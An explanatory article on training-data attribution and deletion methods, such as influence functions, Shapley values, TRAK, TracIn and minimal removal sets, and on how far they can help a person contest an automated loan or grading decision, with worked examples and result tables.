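# Tracing automated decisions to their training data: what attribution and deletion can show a person who contests a decision

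## Why look at the training data when an automated decision is disputed?

Data attribution is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much each example a machine-learning model learned from contributed to one of its predictions. Data deletion involves removing some of those examples and finding out or estimating what the model would have predicted without them. Statisticians and engineers developed both mainly to check their own data and models. More recently, researchers have proposed using them to help people who dispute automated decisions. Banks, employers and public agencies rely on models when they refuse people loans, jobs and benefits, and someone who disputes a refusal may want to know which past cases influenced it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) lists model accountability among the reasons for tracing predictions back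 to their data.

### From past loans to a refusal

Suppose a bank has data on 20,000 finished loans. The data for each loan is a training record. It contains features, which are measured facts such as the borrower's income, debts and length of credit history, and an outcome, either "repaid" or "defaulted", which is called the label. The label is whatever somebody recorded, so if a clerk entered a late payment as a default, the model learns from it as a default.

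The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns a person's features into an estimated probability of repayment. During training, software adjusts the parameters until the estimates fit the labels as closely as possible across all 20,000 records at once. For most kinds of model the records then drop out of the picture. The bank can lock them away and the model will still work, because whatever each record contributed now sits in the parameters, mixed up with the contributions of all the others. (The bank may also have bought the model from a separate developer, in which case the bank may never have held the records at all.)

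The bank enters a new applicant's features into the model, which returns 0.77. The bank lends only above 0.80, so it refuses her. This cut-off, called the threshold, is the bank's choice and is not determined by the data. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) divide lending into much the same stages and stress that anyone who sets a threshold accepts some mistakes in advance. Here, the bank will refuse a few people who would have repaid.

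Her refusal therefore depends on her own features, the old records, the way the bank trained the model and the threshold. Only some complaints require looking at the old records. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank turns down because its system has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. Aisha needs to see and correct her own file, and other people's loan records would not help her. The training data matter when an applicant's file is correct but she still believes the model is wrong about her.

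### Explanation, recourse, contestation and audit

The refused applicant might ask for an explanation of why the model turned her down. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that scholars of accountability have too often treated an explanation as a means of challenge. The organisation (the body that makes the decision with the model and answers for it, here the bank) chooses what goes into the explanation, and the information flows one way. A lender can explain a refusal well and still leave the applicant unable to test any part of the explanation. An explanation that drew on the training data could list the past loans that lowered her score the most.

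If she asks instead what she could change to get a yes next time, she wants recourse. Huang and Grote call recourse forward-looking and cooperative, because the applicant assumes the model is sound and wants advice she can act on. A job applicant can use the advice that one more internship would have got her an interview, but not that she should have been three years younger. The training data are little help here, because the loan applicant can't change other people's loans. At most, they might help her guess whether the advice will still hold after the bank retrains the model on newer loans.

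Contestation means challenging a decision already made as wrong, unlawful or unfair, in order to have somebody review or reverse it. The contestant is the person who does this, or whoever acts for her. Her relationship with the organisation is now adversarial, and the organisation may have reasons to keep its errors quiet. Huang and Grote set a fairly low bar for useful information, which should show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Overturning the decision may take more. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) treats contestability as broader than recourse or appeal, because it requires a way to lodge a challenge and a process for reviewing the decision, as well as an explanation.

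"Wrong" needs some care. Freiesleben and colleagues separate two senses of it:

- A refusal is *normatively* incorrect if this applicant would in fact have repaid.
- A refusal is *epistemically* incorrect if the true probability of repayment for people with her features is above the threshold, and the bank refused her anyway.

An applicant whose true probability is 0.70 might well have repaid. If so, the bank misjudged her, even though it followed its own rule correctly. Bad training records matter mostly for the epistemic sense, because they push the model's estimate away from the true probability. Both senses apply the bank's own standards. A contestant who argues that those standards are unjust or illegal is making a different case, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

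An audit checks whether the system is sound for everyone it is used to assess. The burden of an audit falls more on experts, developers and organisations than on any one applicant. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists the European Union's AI Act among the laws that increasingly require outside assessment of high-risk systems. An auditor would want all the training records, for instance to see whether the labels are less reliable for one group of borrowers than for another. But a clean audit does not settle an individual dispute, in which a person claims that the system was wrong about her. As Huang and Grote observe, a model that is 95% accurate is still wrong about 5% of people.

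### Explaining by features and explaining by records

Most explanations that researchers have built for people who contest a decision concern features. The standard kind, the counterfactual explanation, gives a change in the applicant's features that would have altered the result. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Such methods take the trained model as given. Koh and Liang (2017) pointed out in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* that this leaves open how the model came to be that way.

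A record-based explanation of the same refusal might be "these 40 past loans weighed most heavily against you". If the bank tells her that her income was too low, she can dispute the figure, but she can't tell whether borrowers on her income really did default more often or whether the bank mislabelled a batch of them. With the 40 records, she could object that some are mislabelled, that they date from a recession, or that the borrowers resembled her only in the details the bank recorded.

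*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) gives an example from a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The model had classed a favourable review as negative, and the paper's method found a single training record whose removal would have reversed the result. That record was a hostile review of a different film. Both reviews mentioned sex and drugs, and anyone could see that this likeness was superficial without knowing how the model worked.

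Feature explanations are weaker evidence of a model's mistake than they appear to be. For example, an explanation might indicate that a loan applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a *larger* loan. Freiesleben and colleagues show mathematically that even if she is right to find this absurd, it establishes only that the model is wrong somewhere among cases close to hers. Her own refusal can still be correct. Discrimination is the exception. Huang and Grote think that if a model would have offered a job applicant an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, this alone can be enough to demand a new decision. A list of training records would add little to that evidence.

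Record-based explanations can also mislead because they sound like legal precedent. A judge compares the case at hand with earlier ones, but the bank's model makes no such comparison, and a record can affect the applicant's score in ways that a comparison would never suggest. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that many training images labelled 7 lowered the model's confidence in the right answer for a test image of a 7. Similarly, a loan that somebody repaid in full could count against a good applicant.

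### One question about other data

Attribution and deletion are both ways to find out what the model would have decided if it had been trained on different data. Let p(D) denote the applicant's estimated probability of repayment after training on the full data D, which is 0.77 in the example. Attribution estimates the difference between p(D) and p(D without z) for each record z. Deletion removes a group of records, S, and compares p(D without S) with the threshold. If removing 40 particular loans raises her estimate from 0.77 to 0.81, the bank would have lent to her had the model been trained without those loans.

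Attribution and deletion are closely linked in practice. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) define attribution as predicting how a trained model changes when a group of records is removed. One application they list is machine unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. A person contesting a decision may also want to know what would happen if records were relabeled rather than deleted. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) keeps every record and examines which labels would have to be different to change the prediction, which is a natural question for someone who suspects that the past decisions behind those labels were prejudiced.

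The sure way to answer any of these questions is to change the data and train again. With 20,000 records, testing each one separately takes 20,000 rounds of training. There are nearly 200 million pairs, and far too many larger groups for any computer to test. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that for neural networks, even one record's exact effect can be intractable to compute in the worst case. So nearly everyone works with estimates. The best-known method is the influence function, which estimates without retraining how a prediction would shift if one record had slightly more or less weight.

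### From regression diagnostics to disputed decisions

These methods began in statistics. Statisticians were already leaving out observations in the 1950s to judge how uncertain an estimate was, and they developed the theory of influence functions in the early 1970s. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) then introduced a practical measure that compares a fitted regression with the one an analyst would get after deleting a single data point. Cook showed that the analyst can calculate this measure for every point from the full regression, without refitting it each time.

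Cook tried it on employment figures for 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951 changed the results most, and he noted that it was the first full year of the Korean War. Deleting 1956, the year that fitted the regression worst, changed them much less, so an analyst who had looked only for badly fitting points would have missed the most influential one. Cook and Weisberg (1982) treated the subject at book length in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, and Koh and Liang later started from Cook and Weisberg's result in their work on machine learning.

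Analysts used these diagnostics to check whether one unusual year was distorting a whole regression. In 2017, influence functions had seen little use in machine learning, partly because they required so much computation. Koh and Liang found a way to estimate influence with less computation and tested it on a simple model of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training records with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified image, deleted each in turn and retrained the model. The actual changes closely matched the estimates. Koh and Liang still had largely engineers in mind and used the technique to debug models and find errors in data, though they also mentioned explaining decisions to the people affected.

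Yang and colleagues proposed using deletion to contest automated decisions. They imagined a student who thinks an automated essay grader has marked them unfairly low. If removing a small set of training essays would have raised the mark, and the student can make a case that those essays were mislabelled or irrelevant, that might be a reason to overturn it. The challenge depends mostly on the second condition.

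### What the contestant would need

The proposal works only if the trace from decision to records is accurate, relevant to whether the decision was at fault, and available to the person contesting the decision. All three conditions are open to doubt.

The theory on accuracy is best developed for fairly simple models, and Rubinstein and Hopkins write that significant questions remain about neural networks. Even exact calculations can give different results. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model on images of clothing and computed the effects of its training records exactly. Ranking the records by the effect of deleting them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. An organisation and a person contesting its decision could therefore both calculate correctly and get different lists of the records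 that mattered most.

Fault is harder to establish. Every prediction, even a correct one, depends on some training records, and a sound loan refusal rests partly on the records of past borrowers who did default. Showing that the decision would change without those records therefore doesn't show that anyone was at fault. Yang and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a small set of decisive records implies, and that removing any one of several quite different sets may be enough to flip the same prediction.

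The organisation or the developer holds the training records, which describe other people. Stewart examined 168 legal cases over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had reached an outcome, challengers who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, against 1 of 11 for those who obtained none. The gap is large, but eleven cases are very few, a single researcher did all the coding, and Stewart accepts that challengers with stronger cases were probably more likely to get access. Seeing only the system's outputs also counted as access, so the figures don't show how much the training records would have added.

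## How is a decision traced back to individual training records?

### Leave-one-out retraining

The exact way to measure one training record's contribution is to delete the record and retrain the model, which statisticians call leave-one-out retraining. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant an estimate of 0.770, and a model trained without one loan gives her 0.772. That loan lowered her estimate by 0.002. The method requires no assumptions about the inside of the model, and Hammoudeh and Lowd count laypeople's ability to follow it as a strength.

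The amount of computation is manageable for a small model. If one round of training takes a second, retraining once for each of the 20,000 loans takes under six hours, and the rounds can run on several computers at once. If the bank keeps the resulting models, it can reuse them for the next applicant who complains without any further training.

Neural networks take far longer to train, and two runs on identical data give slightly different scores because training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the records in random order. The effect of one loan in 20,000 may be smaller than that difference, and an analyst can then detect it only by averaging over many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an example with a small language model and only 1,024 training texts. Measuring the effect of removing each of 50 texts, with 50 random starting points, took 2,550 training runs.

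### The influence function

The influence function uses calculus to calculate how fast a prediction changes when a record's weight is reduced slightly. It then treats that rate as constant until the weight reaches zero.

Training looks for the parameters w that make a total loss as small as possible. The loss on a record measures how badly the model fits it. A regularised model also pays a penalty for large parameters, which stops it from fitting a few odd records too closely:

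J(w) = L₁(w) + L₂(w) + … + Lₙ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here Lᵢ(w) is the loss on record i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, use this set-up. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Take away a fraction t of record i's weight, so that t = 0 is the original model and t = 1 is full deletion. The best parameters are now w(t), which minimise J(w) − t·Lᵢ(w).
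2. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇J(w(t)) − t·∇Lᵢ(w(t)) = 0. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to t and set t to 0. The result is H·w′(0) = ∇Lᵢ(w), where w′(0) is the rate at which the parameters start to move. H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of J, and it describes the curvature of the training loss.
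4. Solve for the rate: w′(0) = H⁻¹∇Lᵢ(w).
5. Multiply by ∇f(w), the gradient of the applicant's prediction f, to turn movement in the parameters into movement in her score. Then extend the straight line from t = 0 to t = 1.

The estimated change in her score from deleting record i is therefore

∇f(w)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇Lᵢ(w)

The record's gradient is close to zero if the model already fits the record well and large if it fits badly, so outliers and mislabelled records tend to rank high on these lists.

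The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other records. The total loss is like a bowl with the trained parameters at the bottom. Removing one record hardly moves the parameters if the sides are steep, because many other records hold them in place, but moves them a long way if the bowl is shallow. Finally, the gradient of the prediction determines whether that movement affects the prediction for this applicant. A record that changes only the parameter for self-employment has no effect on the prediction for someone with a salaried job.

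Koh and Liang showed the effect of a shallow direction on data about 20,000 diabetic hospital patients. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 4, of whom 3 had been. A model trained on the remaining data made wrong predictions for many other children. Its parameters were little help in finding the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger parameters than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang traced one wrong prediction, they found that the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record.

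H has one row and one column per parameter. For a credit model with 20 features, it contains 400 numbers, and a laptop can invert it instantly. For a network with a million parameters, it would contain a trillion. Koh and Liang avoid writing H down by using an iterative procedure that directly finds the product of H⁻¹ and the applicant's gradient. Each step takes about as much computation as a gradient. The analyst does this once per applicant, then multiplies the result by each record's gradient.

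The derivation depends on two main assumptions, apart from the loss being smooth enough to differentiate twice:

- *Convexity*: the loss is a single bowl with one lowest point. Otherwise H may have no usable inverse, and retraining might end up in a different valley altogether.
- *Convergence*: training actually reached the bottom. If it stopped early, the slope there is not zero and step 2 is false from the start.

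A regularised logistic regression, the standard simple model for yes-or-no outcomes, satisfies both conditions if the software runs to the end. Neural networks generally satisfy neither, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the link between the formula and real removal tenuous for such networks. The usual repair is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H so that H describes a bowl again. Somebody has to choose the constant, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy is sensitive to the choice.

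Models built from decision trees need another method because they split borrowers into groups by yes-or-no rules and have no smooth parameters of this kind. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe one, LeafRefit, which is exact if deleting a record would not change the splits.

### Five borrowers

A very small example allows the estimate to be checked by hand. Five past borrowers have an income relative to the average, x, and an outcome, y, which is +1 for repaid and −1 for defaulted. The model multiplies income by a single weight w to get a score, and the bank lends if the score is above zero. Least squares, the oldest way of fitting such a model, chooses w to minimise half the sum of the squared errors. There is no penalty here, so λ = 0, and the answer is the sum of all the xy divided by the sum of all the x²:

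w = (1 + 2 + 2 − 3 − 3) / (1 + 4 + 4 + 9 + 9) = −1/27

An applicant with x = 1 scores −0.037, and the bank refuses her. The weight is negative because the two highest earners, D and E, both defaulted, and their records outweigh the other three. Her above-average income therefore slightly lowers her score.

To estimate what would happen without D, start with D's gradient, which is the error times x. The model predicts 3 × (−1/27) = −1/9 for D, the label is −1, and the error is 8/9. So the gradient is 8/9 × 3 = 8/3. The curvature is the sum of the x², which is 27. The applicant's score changes one for one with w, because her x is 1. The estimated change is then

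1 × (1/27) × (8/3) = 8/81 ≈ 0.099

which takes her from −0.037 to +0.062. The bank would have lent to her.

Retraining without D gives w = 2/18, or a score of +0.111. The formula's estimate had the right sign and led to the right decision, but it was exactly two thirds of the actual change, which is 4/27, or about 0.148.

The estimate is one third too small because the formula divides by a curvature of 27, which includes the 9 that D supplies. Removing D leaves a curvature of 18, so the weight moves further than the formula predicts. (The term for D's own curvature dropped out of the derivation in step 3, when t was set to zero.) D's share of the curvature, 9/27 or one third, is called its leverage. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives the true change: 8/81 ÷ 2/3 = 4/27.

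| Borrower | x | Outcome | Leverage | Estimated score without this record | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | defaulted | 0.04 | −0.075 | −0.077 |
| B | 2 | repaid | 0.15 | −0.117 | −0.130 |
| C | 2 | repaid | 0.15 | −0.117 | −0.130 |
| D | 3 | defaulted | 0.33 | +0.062 | +0.111 |
| E | 3 | defaulted | 0.33 | +0.062 | +0.111 |

The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic. It is a Newton step, which Koh and colleagues prove has no error for quadratic losses. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose applying it to every record, which adds almost no computing time for logistic regression. The correction matters most when there are many features relative to the number of records. With 20,000 loans and 20 features, the average leverage is at most about one in a thousand, so the plain formula is accurate enough for a typical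 loan, but a borrower with a very unusual file can have far higher leverage.

Borrower A defaulted, but the applicant's score would be lower without A's record. A earned less than average, so A's default is evidence that people with higher incomes tend to repay, and the applicant has a higher income. Past defaults in the training data therefore do not all count against her.

### Shapley values: a share for each record

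Leave-one-out retraining compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on all the data except one record. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, also average in the effect of adding that record to every smaller collection of the other records. In the example of the five borrowers, this means adding them one at a time, retraining the model after each addition, and noting how much the applicant's score changes. A borrower's Shapley value is the average change from adding that borrower, taken over all possible orders.

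If a model with no data gives a score of zero, the values are +0.256 for A, +0.173 each for B and C, and −0.320 each for D and E. They add up to −0.037, the score she got. In *Data Shapley* (2019), Ghorbani and Zou argue for dividing credit this way because it meets several fairness conditions that leave-one-out does not. For example, a record that never changes the score gets zero, and two records that always contribute equally get equal shares. Only one formula meets all the fairness conditions and also makes the shares add up to the score.

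Deleting A changes the score less than deleting any other record, but A's Shapley value is larger than B's or C's. This is because A comes first in one order out of five, and a model trained on A alone has a weight of 1, so the score jumps from 0 to 1. That case accounts for 0.2 of A's Shapley value of 0.256. The bank never trained a model on A alone, and it is hard to see why someone contesting a decision should care what such a model would have done. Ghorbani and Zou's main concern was how to value data fairly, usually by its contribution to a model's overall performance, and averaging over all collections makes sense for that purpose. Deleting a record from the full data is more relevant to a single disputed refusal.

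The number of possible collections doubles with each added record, so an exact calculation is infeasible for 20,000 loans. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a sampling method that typically needs about as many random orders as there are records and trains a model at every step of each order. For the bank, that would mean training about 400 million models. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes both Shapley values and leave-one-out retraining as requiring too much computation to be practical, even for small models. This seems too strong for leave-one-out retraining outside neural networks, since a regression on 20 features trains quickly.

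### Datamodels and TRAK

Retraining takes fewer runs if each run leaves out many records. Feldman and Zhang, whose method Hammoudeh and Lowd survey, train a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. To find the effect of one record, they compare the average result of the models that included it with the average of those that did not. Each model contributes to the comparison for every record, so 4,000 models were enough for 60,000 images of digits.

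*Datamodels* (2022), by Ilyas and colleagues, extends this approach. Each trained model becomes one row in a new data set. The row marks every training record as included (1) or left out (0) and gives the model's output for the case of interest. A linear regression fitted to these rows is a much simpler model that only predicts the trained models' outputs. It gives each record a coefficient, and the sum of the coefficients for any group of records, plus a constant where the regression has one, predicts the output of a model trained on just that group.

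The result is a record's average effect over many training runs, each on part of the data. It describes how the record tends to affect models built the bank's way, but the applicant was refused by one model from one run. A regression trained without randomness comes out the same on every run over the same data, but with a neural network, the record's effect on the model that refused her may differ from the average.

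Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, put the cost of accurate datamodels at tens or even hundreds of thousands of trainings. TRAK is their cheaper substitute, and it works by making a neural network look like a logistic regression:

1. Near the final parameters, a small change in a parameter changes the network's output roughly in proportion to the slope. So the method treats the network as linear and uses each record's gradient as its list of features.
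2. These lists can have millions of entries. Multiplying them by a random matrix (a random projection) shortens them to some thousands, while roughly preserving how well any two of them line up.
3. With short lists, the curvature matrix is small enough to invert directly, and the known formula for removing a record from a logistic regression applies.
4. The method repeats this for several trained models and averages, because any single run is partly luck.

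Park and colleagues found that TRAK was 100 to 1,000 times faster than datamodels for comparable results on an image task and a language task. The formula in step 3 originally included the division by one minus the leverage. Deng and colleagues note that the working version omits this division because Park's team found that it made little difference, and that the omission essentially turns the formula back into the influence function. In the five-borrower example, the division accounts for the whole difference between +0.111 and +0.062.

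### Following the training run

The influence function and TRAK analyze a model after training has finished. Two other methods use how the model changed during training, which they reconstruct from checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save as training proceeds.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. Neural networks learn in many small steps, each using a few records. TracIn adds up how much the steps that used a given record lowered or raised the loss on the applicant's case. In practice, at each saved checkpoint, it multiplies the record's gradient by the applicant's gradient and by the step size (the learning rate), then sums the results. Calculating the loss requires a label, but nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An analyst would have to choose a label, most naturally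 "repaid", and see which records lowered the predicted probability of repayment.

TracIn tallies what happened at the training steps that used a record. This is different from what would have happened without the record, so Hammoudeh and Lowd don't list TracIn among the methods that estimate leave-one-out effects. In the example of the five borrowers, suppose training continues after the weight has settled at −1/27. At every further step, D and E pull the score down and A, B and C pull it up by the same total amount, so the score doesn't change. But TracIn's running total for D keeps growing as long as training continues, while the true effect of deleting D stays at 0.148. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions another known weakness, which is that TracIn gives too much credit to outlying records with very large gradients.

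Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, does try to estimate what would have happened without the record. It builds on unrolling, which treats the whole training run as one long calculation, gives the record slightly less weight at every step where it appears, and follows the effect through all the later steps to the final parameters. Unrolling doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum or training to have reached one. Done in full, it requires storing the parameters from every step, perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies. SOURCE instead divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as roughly constant within each. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints.

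The approach suits models trained in stages. For example, a developer might train a credit model on national data, and the bank then continue training it on its own loans. The influence function cannot separate the two stages, and it assumes that the final parameters are the best fit to both sets of data, which they probably aren't. For a simple model trained to the end, SOURCE approximately reduces to the influence function, so it would put the applicant at about +0.062 without D and fall short for the same reason as the influence function.

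More exact versions of unrolling exist. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one of them, MAGIC, takes a lot of computation when many predictions must be traced one by one, and the paper offers approximations that take less in that case. An auditor checking thousands of refusals would run into this problem, but a person contesting one decision would not.

### Why similar records are not enough

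Finding the past borrowers who most resemble the applicant takes by far the least computation of any approach. In the example, the borrowers nearest to her are B and C. Both repaid and both raised her score, so they don't explain the refusal. A and D are equally far from her and both defaulted, but one raised her score and the other lowered it more than any other record did.

Measuring how closely training records resemble a case does not account for how training combined those records. In Koh and Liang's experiment with handwritten digits, many training images of a 7 had a harmful influence on the model's prediction for a test image of a 7. When they dropped the curvature term from their formula, all of those images appeared to help. Park and colleagues found that similarity measures often turn up convincing-looking examples but could not predict how the neural networks they tested would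 respond to a change in the training data.

The exception is models that decide by finding the nearest past cases and taking a vote, because those nearest records do cause the decision. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe fast, exact leave-one-out formulas for such models. Some researchers also use these models as stand-ins for more complicated ones, but a person contesting a decision this way would, strictly speaking, be learning about the stand-in.

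Similar records can still help someone dispute a decision. If a past borrower with nearly the same file got a loan and repaid it, that record may support a complaint about inconsistency. Comparing the two cases does not show what caused the refusal.

### Cost and access

The table uses the bank's 20,000 loans. "Code" means the training program with its settings, and "weights" means the final parameters.

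| Method | What it estimates | Main computing cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Her score had this record been absent | 20,001 trainings, and several times more if training is random | Data, code |
| Influence function | The same, extrapolated from a tiny change in weight | No retraining; one curvature calculation per applicant and one gradient per record | Data, weights, loss function |
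| Shapley values | A fair share of the score for each record | About 400 million trainings with sampling | Data, code |
| Datamodels | The average effect of including the record, over many random subsets | Tens to hundreds of thousands of trainings, reusable for other applicants | Data, code |
| TRAK | An approximation to the datamodel answer | Several trained models, and one gradient per record for each | Data, weights, and code if more models have to be trained |
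| TracIn | How far training steps on this record changed the loss on her case | No retraining; one gradient per record at each checkpoint | Data, checkpoints, loss function, learning rates |
| SOURCE | Her score had this record counted for less throughout training | No retraining; gradients and curvature at about six checkpoints | Data, checkpoints, training settings |
| Similarity search | Which records resemble her | One comparison per record | Data, and weights if the comparison uses the model's internal features |

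Every method in the table requires the training data, so a person contesting a decision can't use any of them if they have only the refusal, or can only send test cases to the model and read the scores. An expert who has the data but not the code could build a similar model and trace its decision, but the bank could fairly reply that it had used a different model.

For a simple credit model, the best approach is probably to shortlist records using the influence function with the leverage correction, then check the top few by actually retraining the model. The shortlist needs only the data, the finished model and its loss function, and each retraining check takes seconds. For a large neural network, even the checks take a lot of computation. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, cut the number of retrainings in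 a standard test of these methods by a factor of two to five, but the test still requires retraining the model on many different subsets.

Checkpoints are harder to obtain than the other requirements because, if they weren't saved, nobody can recover them without repeating the training run. Whether a person contesting a refusal can use TracIn or SOURCE therefore depends on what the developer chose to save, possibly years earlier. Saving more need not slow training much. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) recorded a compressed gradient for every record while fine-tuning a billion-parameter language model, which made training 2.6% slower.

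## How many records would have to be removed to change the decision?

Ranking the bank's 20,000 loans by influence doesn't show whether the applicant's refusal depended on one of them or on thousands. To find out, Yang and colleagues search for the minimal removal set, the smallest group of training records whose removal before training would have changed a given decision. A person contesting the decision can then challenge those records as mislabelled or irrelevant.

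### Two ways to search

Yang and colleagues considered decisions with two possible outcomes and models for which the influence function works well. Their first algorithm has four steps:

1. For every training record, use the influence function to estimate how far the applicant's predicted probability would move if the record were deleted.
2. Sort the records so that those doing most to keep her on the refused side of the threshold come first.
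3. Go down the list, adding up the estimates, until her original probability plus the running total crosses the threshold.
4. Return the records counted so far, or nothing if the list runs out first.

The applicant has a probability of 0.77 and needs more than 0.80. If removing each record at the top of her list raises her probability by about 0.001, the search stops after roughly 30 records.

The second algorithm searches for a smaller set within that one. It moves the model's parameters to roughly where they would be without the 30 records, re-estimates each record's influence from there, and looks for a smaller group that would be enough to change the decision. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average. The sets often became much smaller; on an essay-grading task, the average fell from 352 records to 134. But the algorithm only searches inside the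 first set, so it can't add a useful record that the first algorithm left out.

Both algorithms rely on estimates throughout, so the sets they return still need a retraining check.

### Results on five text tasks

Yang and colleagues did this retraining check on five tasks: sorting film reviews into positive and negative, doing the same for tweets, telling joy from sadness, detecting hate speech, and picking out the top 10% of student essays as "A" grades. The model was always a regularised logistic regression, using either word counts or BERT features, which are lists of numbers that the existing language model BERT produces for each text. The table shows the results for the second algorithm, with percentages of all test cases.

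| Task | Training texts | Features | Set found | Change confirmed by retraining | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | Word counts | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| | | BERT | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Essays | 11,678 | Word counts | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| | | BERT | 9% | 8% | 135 |
| Joy or sadness | 9,025 | Word counts | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| | | BERT | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | Word counts | 67% | 60% | 415 |
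| | | BERT | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | Word counts | 99% | 91% | 177 |
| | | BERT | 90% | 68% | 569 |

For tweets with BERT features, about one set in four failed to flip the prediction when it was removed and the model retrained, so Yang and colleagues are a bit generous in writing that this almost always works. The larger sets from the first algorithm flipped it more often (73% of test cases against 68% on that task), presumably because a larger set leaves more room for error in the estimates. Someone contesting a decision who can get the model retrained a few times might do best to start with the larger set and shrink it only as long as retraining still flips the decision.

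A removal set exists for almost any lower essay grade, even if it is enormous, because a model trained only on the A essays would give practically everyone an A. Where the search found no set, the estimated effects had never added up to enough, so the results aren't evidence that most grades were robust. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, suspect that the cause was the shortage of A essays combined with a threshold of 0.5. The hate-speech data were similarly lopsided, but Yang's team had lowered the threshold to 0.25 for them.

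The averages also make the typical set look larger than it is. When Su and colleagues reran the film-review experiment with BERT features and slightly different settings, they found a median of 76 records among the confirmed sets, compared with an average of 303 in the original experiment. A minority of test cases needed very large sets. The size of the set depended partly on the model's confidence, but some confident predictions had small sets.

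### Arguing that the records don't belong

The film review described earlier, which the model misclassified because of a single hostile review of another film, is about the easiest kind of case to contest. An ordinary influence ranking might also have put that record first, but it wouldn't have shown that removing it was enough to change the decision. The record was correctly labeled, so a person contesting the decision could object only that the record was irrelevant.

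Irrelevance is harder to argue in the other case Yang and colleagues describe. Human graders had given an A to an essay about a brave cyclist, and the model gave it a lower grade. Removing one record was again enough to reverse the result. That record was an essay graded below A about the mood of a memoir, and it argued that the person at the memoir's centre was happy. Yang's team think the student could reasonably call this irrelevant. The school could reasonably reply that an essay grader is supposed to learn what good writing looks like from essays on many subjects, so a difference in subject is a weak reason to remove one. A wrong label is easier to establish, because somebody can check it against the original file.

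The search cannot tell faulty records from sound ones, and Yang and colleagues say that a person has to judge the records it finds. Judging one record takes a few minutes, but judging 150 is substantial work and will probably give a mixed result. Suppose the applicant shows that 30 of the 150 loans in her set are mislabelled and the other 120 are fine. Removing all 150 would have changed the decision, but she has grounds for removing only the 30. She needs a new retraining check with only those 30 removed, and the result may well still be a refusal.

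### When several sets would do

In the example with five borrowers, deleting either D or E alone reverses the refusal. There are therefore two minimal removal sets with no member in common, and the first algorithm will report whichever of the two borrowers comes first in the file.

Suppose the method reports only D. The bank pulls the file, confirms that D defaulted, and considers the complaint answered. But removing E alone would also have reversed the refusal, and E's default might be a clerk's mistake. The bank didn't check E because E wasn't in the reported set. Confirming that the records in one set are correct therefore doesn't rule out that the refusal depended on an error in another record.

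If D turns out to be the faulty record, the bank can't defend the refusal by pointing to E, because the model trained without D approves the applicant even with E still in the data. A second set therefore does little to weaken a challenge based on a demonstrably wrong record, but it does rule out the stronger claim that D was the only reason for the refusal.

A more serious problem is that either side can choose a set that helps its case. Among 20,000 loans there may be many small sets whose removal would reverse a close decision, and any large collection of records contains some that look odd. An applicant who keeps searching may eventually find a set full of doubtful records, and a bank choosing which set to disclose could pick one whose records look sound. It would be safer to decide which records are faulty on grounds unrelated to the applicant, remove them all and retrain. The minimal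 removal set would then serve mainly to suggest which records to check first.

When training involves randomness, the set may also differ from one training run to the next, as Yang and colleagues point out.

### The same search in economics

The same problem had already come up in economics, where Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) asked, in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, how much of a published study's data one would have to drop to reverse its conclusion. They score each observation by its estimated influence, sort the scores and add up the largest, much as Yang's first algorithm does. Yang's team developed that algorithm independently and learned of the earlier work during peer review.

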